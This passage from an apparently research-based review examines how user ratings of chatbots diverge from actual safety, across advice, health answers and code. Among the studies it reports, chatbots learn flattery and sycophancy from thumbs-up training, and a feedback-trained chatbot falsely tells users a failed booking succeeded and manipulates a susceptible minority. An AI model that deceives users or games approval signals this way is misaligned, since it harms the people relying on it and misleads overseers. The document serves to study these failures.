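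The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and wellness and less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations, so a company that evaluated a random sample of its conversations would spend much of the evaluation on programming help.

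With cases this rare, if the software wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe risk to beliefs, about two-thirds of the conversations it labelled severe would be mistakes. The researchers say that their labels sometimes contradicted their summaries of the same conversations, and that the method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

Risk also does not always lead to harm. Someone who sends a chatbot's message word for word, for example, may be glad they did. The researchers therefore looked for signs that users had been harmed, and found apparent false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretted or out-of-character actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because a user who regrets sending a message may never return to the chat to say so.

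Chatbots distorted users' beliefs much more often by agreeing with their suspicions than by making things up, which they seldom did. These suspicions were most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. For instance, some chatbots declared that a user's partner was clearly a narcissist, though they had heard only the user's account and the user had no easy way to check the diagnosis.

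Users rated a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, as described in the section on study designs. Approval was above average for risky conversations and for those that seemed to have left users with a false belief. It was well below average both when users seemed to have acted against their own values and when they seemed to have adopted a judgment that wasn't really theirs.

The likely reason is that users notice some harms and not others. A man who sends his ex-partner an aggressive message that a chatbot wrote may get an angry reply within minutes. Users who sent such messages wrote that they regretted it instantly, or that "it wasn't me". A woman who wrongly believes that her colleagues are plotting against her gets no such correction, and may see their growing coldness as proof. Most users who appeared to hold false beliefs expressed no regret, although some had ended relationships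 or lost money because of those beliefs.

Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers detected harm. They treated regret as one of the main signs that a user had acted against their values, and people who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs up. The signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. The researchers would have missed anyone who realised that the chatbot had misled them and left without saying so. The figure for value judgments may also rest on few conversations, since the researchers found no clear case of this harm among the 1.5 million from December.

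The researchers point out two further problems. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs up after 50 messages may have been for a well-written letter and not for the earlier flattery. And nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid answer. The live-chat experiment partly addresses the second problem. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to an agreeing or a critical chatbot, and the agreeing one got higher ratings. But the critical chatbot was instructed to condemn its users, which most people wouldn't call candid.

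### Well-being weeks later

In the trial described earlier, Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people's lives improve when they like and follow a chatbot's advice. One group talked to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received tips on hobbies.

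The first group followed more advice but was no better off for it. The difference in well-being between the groups at follow-up was −0.02 on the researchers' combined score, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better.

A company could still make these results look impressive by comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't. Those who followed it rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale, and their well-being improved more. But people who followed tips about hobbies showed the same pattern. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or those who were ready to change something would have felt better anyway. Some participants may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since nobody checked whether they had followed the advice.

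People followed advice on serious matters almost as readily as advice on trivial ones. Of those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. The researchers worry that users don't adjust their reliance to the stakes. Their reliance would be overtrust only if the advice didn't warrant it, and harmful advice was rare in the trial and no more common when the stakes were high. But the participants couldn't have known that, and they might have followed worse advice just as readily.

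The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one. It also involved a single conversation, while the cases that have caused the most concern involved heavy use over a long time.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied longer use by having 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbots differed in how hard they tried to befriend the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest. Some participants discussed emotional and personal topics, and others British politics.

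The researchers controlled the chatbot's friendliness precisely with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Multiplying the list by 1 produced the most relationship-seeking chatbot, multiplying by 0 left the model unchanged, and multiplying by −1 produced the coldest chatbot. Users can't easily talk a chatbot out of such a change, though they sometimes can with written instructions.

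In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking chatbots more helpful, but they felt sadder when conversations with them ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. Engagement and attachment both peaked at a relationship-seeking multiplier of 0.5, below the highest setting. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3.

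After four weeks, the relationship-seeking chatbots had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects. An evaluator who relied on first-day ratings would have chosen a relationship-seeking chatbot for an advantage that mostly wore off.

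The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People at first liked the chatbot 3.9 points more when they talked about emotional matters, but a month later their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of people who had talked about politics. The emotional conversations may not have done harm. Compared with 1,506 other people who had only one conversation, those who discussed emotions for a month were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were better off. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

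Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern is found in addiction, but it is only a possible warning sign and doesn't show that someone is addicted. They put 23% of participants in this category, though about 25% would have ended up there if everyone's liking and wanting had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, it was one more for every 11.

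### Harms that users do notice

Users dislike some kinds of bad advice. In *Chatbots and Mental Health*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues studied companion chatbots, which companies sell as artificial friends or partners. They found signs of mental health crises in a small but meaningful share of real conversations, and the chatbots they tested often failed to recognise distress or respond to it properly. In an experiment, consumers reacted negatively to risky and unhelpful replies. The researchers consider this a threat to the companies' reputations, so in this case companies have a commercial reason to protect their users.

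People can also notice when a chatbot's reasoning is poor. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted a chatbot's moral advice if the chatbot justified it badly. But people might still adopt bad advice if the chatbot argues for it well.

The result probably differs from that for flattering replies because a dismissive answer to someone in despair is visibly wrong, while agreement in a quarrel looks like support. A person in crisis may still react differently from consumers, and might welcome a reply that others find alarming.

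An average rating can hide harm even when every affected user notices it. Suppose 2% of a companion chatbot's conversations involve a crisis, the chatbot handles all of them badly, and all of those users give a thumbs down. If 90% of the other conversations get a thumbs up, the overall approval rate is 88.2%. Raising approval of the crisis conversations to 90% would increase the overall rate by only 1.8 percentage points, less than the company might gain by making the chatbot slightly more flattering in ordinary conversations. Evaluators should therefore report the ratings of crisis conversations separately and have clinicians review those conversations regardless of rating.

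## Health answers and computer code

For health answers and code, an evaluator can compare users' confidence with an outside standard, which isn't possible for advice on whether a man should apologise to his sister. A doctor can check whether a young baby should drink water, and a tester can try to break into a program. Users usually can't check the answers or code themselves. They ask about a symptom because they don't know what it means, and a program with a security hole runs like a secure one until somebody attacks it.

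The standard isn't perfect, since doctors can disagree about an answer just as the psychiatrists did. A bigger gap in the evidence is that many studies checked only the output or questioned only the users. Those that questioned users mostly asked about trust, satisfaction or confidence, not felt safety.

### How often health answers are unsafe

In late 2024, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues collected 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" (*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, 2025). Fifteen physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer problematic if it was worse than what a specialist would write. A problematic answer could be unsafe, false, incomplete or badly written, or it could omit an important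 question about the patient.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

Gemini's rate of unsafe answers can be derived from the test statistics in the paper. Claude gave significantly fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and Llama, but Gemini's rate did not differ significantly from any other model's.

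An answer counted as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. For example, GPT-4o suggested water, soup and herbal tea for clearing mucus from a child's throat without asking the child's age. These drinks are fine for a ten-year-old but can kill an infant. Failing to ask about the patient was the most common fault overall. The 13.5% is the share of answers that could hurt some of the people who might ask the question, so the share of people actually hurt would be much smaller.

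Draelos and colleagues multiply the lowest unsafe rate, 5%, by the 43 million Americans who ask chatbots medical questions each month, which gives over two million unsafe answers a month. But they chose questions that ask for advice on diagnosis or treatment because these are the riskiest, so the rate for all medical questions is probably lower.

Only one physician rated each answer, so a strict or lenient physician could shift the rates. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable, because the same physician rated all four answers to a question. The study can't show whether chatbots are more dangerous than doctors, since nobody rated doctors' answers to the same questions.

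These chatbots are now old. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (July 2026) asked three newer ones 150 questions about lungs and breathing. Two respiratory physicians rated each answer against a standard written in advance. A third of the questions described emergencies. For these, the last column shows how often the chatbots recommended care that was not urgent enough.

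| Chatbot | Acceptable answers | Major safety errors | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 3.3% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 6.0% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 10.0% | 22% |

Chatbots may have improved more than the two tables suggest, because Xiao and colleagues included far more emergencies than patients normally ask about and defined errors differently. Still, the results show that newer chatbots can make serious mistakes and give inconsistent answers. When the researchers asked every question again about ten days later, Grok's second answer was clinically inconsistent with its first in about 15% of cases, which a user who asks only once has no way to notice.

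### When the test format changes the result

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, a much higher figure. This figure comes from 64 answers to only four cases, each in 16 versions. Two cases described a severe asthma attack, and two described a dangerous complication of diabetes. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and could not ask questions.

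In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models one version of each of these four cases. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's wording but asked for a single letter, the rate was 21%.

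The 50% is less alarming than it looks because the model recommended same-day care in all of those free-text answers. The scale had no option for same-day care, so the answers counted as C, care within 24 to 48 hours. Many answers also told patients to seek more urgent care if they had a particular symptom, which a single-message test can't score properly.

Forcing a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In a separate test of an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so these findings do not show that it is safe. They show that evaluators should use the format that patients see and check how much the result depends on the scoring.

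The under-triage rate was lower for psychiatric emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%. In all 23 trials, the chatbot recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediate care.

### Whether users can tell good answers from bad

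The studies described so far measured only the quality of answers. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) also measured how much people trusted the answers. The researchers took 150 questions from patients on an online forum where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate. The researchers then showed 96 people a mix of accurate GPT-3 answers, less accurate ones and doctors' replies, without saying who had written them.

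On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their trust at 4.26 for GPT-3's accurate answers, 4.06 for its less accurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors' replies. They considered 95%, 87% and 81% of the answers valid, respectively, and were about equally willing to follow the advice in all three groups. Participants thus trusted GPT-3's answers only slightly less when physicians had judged them less accurate.

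Participants may have been less gullible than this suggests. The four physicians who judged the answers knew that an AI had written them, and an answer could be labelled less accurate even if three of them said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". When six other physicians rated the answers without knowing the source, their ratings showed no significant difference between GPT-3 and the doctors. Some answers may therefore have received the low label partly because the first four physicians knew they came from an AI.

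Participants may also have trusted the doctors' replies less because of how they were written, taking clear writing as a sign of safety. They found these replies harder to understand, and some were hurried notes with spelling mistakes.

In a smaller comparison in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. Laypeople trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. But they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With so few raters, these patterns may not hold more widely.

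The largest study to measure both felt and actual safety involved people preparing for their own medical appointments. Researchers at Google randomly assigned users of its health app to an ordinary chatbot or one with detailed instructions for preparing patients, both using the same model (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, 2026). Of the 866 conversations analyzed, 460 were followed by a user survey, and clinicians reviewed 272 without knowing the study's design.

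With the detailed instructions, the share of users who felt prepared rose from 57.0% to 73.8%, and the share who were satisfied rose from 62.0% to 74.0%. Clinicians also found that the chatbot prepared patients more thoroughly, so users had some reason to be happier. But clinicians did not rate it safer. They gave good safety ratings throughout to 93.7% of its conversations, compared with 96.4% for the ordinary chatbot. This difference could be due to chance, but the 95% interval runs from about 8 points worse to 3 points better, so the study doesn't rule out a meaningful loss of safety.

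Tan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between users' survey answers and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. They conclude that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. That is probably right, but their test was not very sensitive. They looked for correlations stronger than 0.30, so a weaker one could exist. Clinicians also rated nearly every conversation as safe, which left few unsafe ones for users to notice.

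Other experiments measure only perception. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested how warnings affect people who read a chatbot's health answers. Participants reported how much they trusted such chatbots, whether they preferred them to a search engine, and how confident they were about when to rely on them. A warning that lowers trust is useful only if trust falls more for wrong answers than for right ones. An evaluator could test this by showing people a mix of answers known to be right or wrong and comparing the warning's effect on trust in each kind.

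### Whether a chatbot improves decisions

A user can distrust a good answer or ignore a bad one, so accurate answers don't guarantee good decisions. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 600 people in Germany. Each read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms, and chose again. The table shows the share of correct choices.

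| Type of case | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergency | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| See a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Treat at home | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

ChatGPT's advice changed people's decisions but not their overall accuracy. After reading it, 13% chose more urgent care and 4% chose less urgent care. Fewer people correctly chose to stay at home. More may have recognised an emergency, but that increase wasn't statistically significant because only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case.

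Overall accuracy gives these two changes equal weight. For a patient, a needless visit to the doctor is usually much less serious than staying at home with a heart attack. ChatGPT's advice might therefore have made people safer without making them more accurate, though it would also have made clinics busier. Evaluators should report the two kinds of error separately.

Kopka and colleagues also report how often people changed their minds after good and bad advice, but these counts are inconsistent. They list 170 people who were wrong at first and then got correct advice from Ada, although only about 141 people in that group were wrong at first. The table is more reliable than these counts.

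The trial measured decisions, not trust, and participants saw a finished answer instead of chatting. It also took place in March 2024, when chatbots had only a modest advantage over their users. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that language models chose the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases and laypeople in 47% to 62%.

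An AI's health answers can be less accurate in live conversation, because users may leave out something important. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which diagnostic accuracy was 94.5% when the AI received a full written case, but 34.5% when laypeople had to describe the case to it. A chatbot that passes a test on written cases may therefore be much less useful to a patient.

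One remedy is for the chatbot to ask more questions, which addresses the most common fault that Draelos and colleagues found. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 people with symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. Four versions interviewed the user, and the fifth let the user decide what to mention. Among people who later reported a doctor's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were about 28% more likely to include it in their list of five possibilities. This result is only about diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether people then made better decisions or trusted the chatbot appropriately.

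A language model's wrong answer can mislead even experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer about 35% of the time. When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician failed to switch to the correct answer about 36% of the time.

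### Code that seems secure

Perry and colleagues ran the classic experiment on code in 2022 with codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They recruited mostly university students, along with some professional programmers. Of the 47 people whose results they analysed, 33 could use the assistant and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web, and everyone knew that the tasks were about security.

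Participants had up to two hours for a set of short tasks, and the researchers scored five of them: encrypting a message, signing a message so that others could verify the sender, opening files only from one permitted folder, adding a name to a database, and turning a number into text in the language C. Two raters checked each answer for specific mistakes. In the database task, for example, an answer was insecure if someone could type a database command in place of a name and have the program run it.

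These are the shares of secure and insecure answers. The remaining answers were partly secure, had a less serious flaw, or could not be scored, often because the code did not run.

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a message | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Restrict file access | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
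| Add to a database | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Number to text in C | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

People with the assistant wrote secure answers less often than people without it on four of the five tasks. They did slightly better on the C task, but there the assistant often replied in the wrong programming language, and nobody copied its output directly.

The evidence is weaker than the consistent pattern suggests, because the comparison group had only 14 people. Across all the tasks, having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a more secure answer, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.28 to 1.02, which narrowly includes 1, or no effect. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the database task. In the text, 7% of people without the assistant wrote insecure code, which makes the difference significant (p = 0.041). In the results table, the figure is 21%, and the difference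 could easily be chance (p is about 0.3).

After each task, participants rated how secure they thought their answer was. On every task, those with the assistant gave higher average ratings than those without it. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. That comparison is fragile because the 2.0 average comes from only two people.

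### Why the same people have to answer both questions

Suppose half of a company's programmers feel confident about their code, and a separate audit finds that half of the company's programs are insecure. The confident programmers may have written all the secure programs, which would justify their confidence, or all the insecure ones. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing each programmer's confidence with the security of that programmer's own code.

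The comparison group matters too, because programmers may overrate their code even without an assistant. A study of only people with the assistant could have found overconfidence, but not whether the assistant increased it. Perry and colleagues randomly assigned the assistant and measured both confidence and code security, so they could see that it raised confidence even on tasks where the code was less secure.

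In the same study, people who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. On the file task, average trust was 1.5 among those with secure answers and 4.0 among those with insecure ones. On the signing task, the average of 1.0 for secure answers came from a single person. A programmer who already knows about security may both write better code and spot the assistant's mistakes, so these results don't show that distrust protects people.

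The way participants used the assistant may help explain what went wrong. Only 1% of their requests mentioned security, even though they knew it was the subject of the study. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 7% for those with experience. One participant tested the assistant's signing code, saw that it worked, and submitted it. The code was insecure, but an ordinary test of whether a program works doesn't reveal that.

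### Current coding agents

The percentages from 2022 can't be applied to current coding agents. Participants in that study asked for short pieces of code and pasted them in. An agent can now write a whole program, run it, read error messages and correct its mistakes. It can also check its code for known security flaws if asked.

Results varied even with early models. Perry and colleagues describe an earlier controlled experiment, which used a weaker model and only the language C, as inconclusive about whether the assistant made code less secure. Results from their own C task were also inconclusive. The effect may depend on the language and the task.

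Better models don't guarantee safer programs or users who judge safety more accurately. If an agent makes a tenth as many security mistakes per thousand lines but its user produces ten times as many lines, the total number of mistakes stays the same. The user may also read less of the code. Evaluators should therefore count security mistakes per finished program as well as per thousand lines, and record how much of the code the user reviewed.

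To find out whether the overconfidence persists, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a current agent, more professional programmers and larger programs. One group could work without an agent, a second with an agent, and a third with an agent instructed to check its code for security flaws. Before seeing the test results, each participant would estimate the chance that an independent tester could break into their program. If the third group's programs were safer than the second group's, but its participants' estimates were just as far from the testers' results, the check would have improved actual safety without improving calibration.

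## What happens when a product is tuned to perception scores

Companies collect ratings partly to act on them. If users trust one version of a coding assistant more, its developer can release that version or train the next one to score even higher. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it used to measure once people make it a target. Even if a perception score starts as a fair guide to actual safety, it may become a poor one after a company has spent a year raising it.

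### Choosing the highest-rated version

Suppose a company builds 100 versions of a delivery robot and releases the one that pedestrians rate safest. Assume that felt and actual safety are jointly normal across the versions, with correlation r, and measure both in standard deviations from the average version. A version whose felt safety is f then has this expected actual safety:

E(actual | felt = f) = r × f

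If felt-safety ratings are normally distributed, the top-rated of 100 robots will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Its actual safety will on average be 2.5r standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between felt and actual safety. The chosen robot would therefore be 0.75 standard deviations safer than average if r is 0.3, and less safe by the same amount if r is −0.3. If robots average 10 near passes per 1,000 encounters with a standard deviation of 2, a robot with the same high rating would have about 8.5 near passes at the positive correlation and 11.5 at the negative one.

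Testing more versions increases the expected gain or loss in actual safety. The top-rated of 10 versions scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on perceived safety, and the top-rated of 1,000 about 3.2, so at r = −0.3 the expected loss of actual safety grows from 0.46 to 0.97 standard deviations. Even at r = 0.3, the top-rated robot of 100 has about a 22% chance of being less safe than the average one.

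Tuning can also lower r itself. Designers can raise felt safety by removing hazards or by adding safety cues. If the two vary independently, and cues have no effect on actual safety, the correlation is:

r = h / √(h² + c²)

h and c are the standard deviations in felt safety across versions that are due to hazards and to cues, respectively. If the two are equal, the correlation r is 0.71. But designers who need higher ratings soon notice that a friendly voice adds 1.4 points, compared with 0.2 for better brakes, and is cheaper. They try out many voices, colours and phrases and leave the brakes alone. Once c is three times h, r is 0.32, and it can fall below zero if the cues also make pedestrians careless. A high correlation measured before the tuning began is therefore weak evidence that the tuning is harmless.

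### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

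Automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back daily, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company released the new version because users had responded well, a decision it now calls wrong. It had seen the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

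The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had already rewarded the model for thumbs-ups, so more of them in the test would mainly have shown that the training had worked.

This case is better evidence of a failed evaluation than of how much harm thumbs ratings cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. The company doesn't report how many people the update harmed. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thinks the thumbs signal was probably too easy to exploit. He also asks whether the new version might have been better for most purposes and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate. If so, its good average ratings were accurate, and OpenAI's mistake was relying on an average.

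OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few months later, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, but also watches how often they return. The April version reportedly did well on return visits too, so that measure would not have exposed the problem.

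OpenAI has since measured some of these behaviours directly. In early tests on live traffic, it found that sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. In October 2025 it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

### A live test with heart emojis

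A randomised experiment at Meta gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to an answer. Hearts measure approval rather than felt safety. They first trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

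They then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% higher | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% higher | 16% lower | 2.8% |

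The safety score fell too, by a similar amount in both tuned versions. The most heavily tuned chatbot began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving, perhaps because users often leave a heart at the end of a friendly chat. Both tuned versions ended about half as many answers with a question as the untuned version. If the same happened in medical conversations, chatbots might ask even fewer of the questions about the patient that Draelos and colleagues found missing.

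The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the gain was 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The heart predictor correctly forecast that users would give more hearts, but more hearts no longer meant better answers.

Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts were negatively correlated with safety, perhaps partly because users seldom reward a refusal, even a justified one. Hearts were positively correlated with helpfulness, yet helpfulness fell as well, which the simple selection model would not predict. The researchers attribute this to a limited training budget, in which tuning for hearts leaves less for improving helpfulness. A positive correlation between ratings and a quality therefore does not guarantee that tuning for ratings will improve that quality if the tuning displaces other work.

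The helpfulness and safety scores came from models trained on annotators' judgments, not from counts of harm. The experiment shows that tuning for approval can make answers worse by a company's own standards, but it doesn't measure how many people this would hurt.

### When training increases flattery

Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which answers people prefer and scores the chatbot's answers during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a chatbot agree more with users' mistakes. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot agrees with it in a share p of its answers before the training. For light training, the change in that share is approximately:

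change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

β is the strength of the training. The difference in brackets decides the direction, much as the sign of r does for the delivery robot. The term p(1 − p) limits the size of the change. It is 0.16 for a chatbot that agrees 20% of the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time, so the same biased scores do about 16 times as much damage to the first chatbot.

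Heavier training on perception scores can reverse the effect on flattery, because the result depends increasingly on the highest-scoring answers. If a few flattering answers score extremely high, flattery can become more common even though flattering answers score worse on average. An evaluator who compares only the averages would miss this.

To measure how often scores are biased, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. Publicly available preference models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several answers and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The same preference model can make a chatbot more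 honest about some subjects and less honest about others.

A test in *Who's in Charge?* suggests that training on human preferences does not always make chatbots worse. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into distorting users' beliefs or making value judgments and decisions for them. They sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a preference model to choose the best from larger and larger sets. The share of harmful answers among those chosen barely changed as the sets grew. Users' thumbs ratings favour conversations with these risks, so a preference model that matched those ratings would have been expected to pick more harmful answers from larger sets.

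This preference model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have offset users' liking for the risky ones. The result is only partly reassuring, because the preference model didn't reduce harmful answers either. An average change close to zero could also hide increases on some prompts and decreases on others, as in Shapira and colleagues' data. The prompts were artificial. The language model grading the answers also sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference, which could hide a small effect.

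### Harm to a small minority of users

An older experiment shows how tuning can harm a few users while leaving the average almost unchanged. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed temptations such as drugs or theft with a chatbot therapist. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in.

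Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot came to encourage them and still gave the others appropriate advice. It told the groups apart by clues in users' backgrounds, such as signs that they depended heavily on the chatbot. An evaluator who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of travelling, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training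 data. Adding them did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence.

Language models played the users in these experiments, and real people may reward such behaviour less often. The chatbot was also far weaker than current ones. The study shows what can happen when a reward has this flaw, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in products.

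### Tuning for warmth, trust and comfort

A cue that raises ratings, such as warmth, can also create the hazard. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style without changing their content, then trained five models on the results. The warmer models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 on medical questions. When the user's message expressed sadness, the average gap grew to 11.9 points.

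The researchers also trained three models on cold, neutral rewrites of the same answers. These did about as well as the original models or better, so the training process itself didn't cause the problem. The warm versions also performed about as well as the original models on standard tests of mathematics and refusing harmful requests, and only the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. A company that ran only those tests would conclude that it had changed only the tone.

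In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, a friendly style did not make people more certain that they were right. But the researchers controlled whether each reply agreed with the user. When a developer trains a model to be warmer, the content of its replies can also change, and the model may start to agree with users more.

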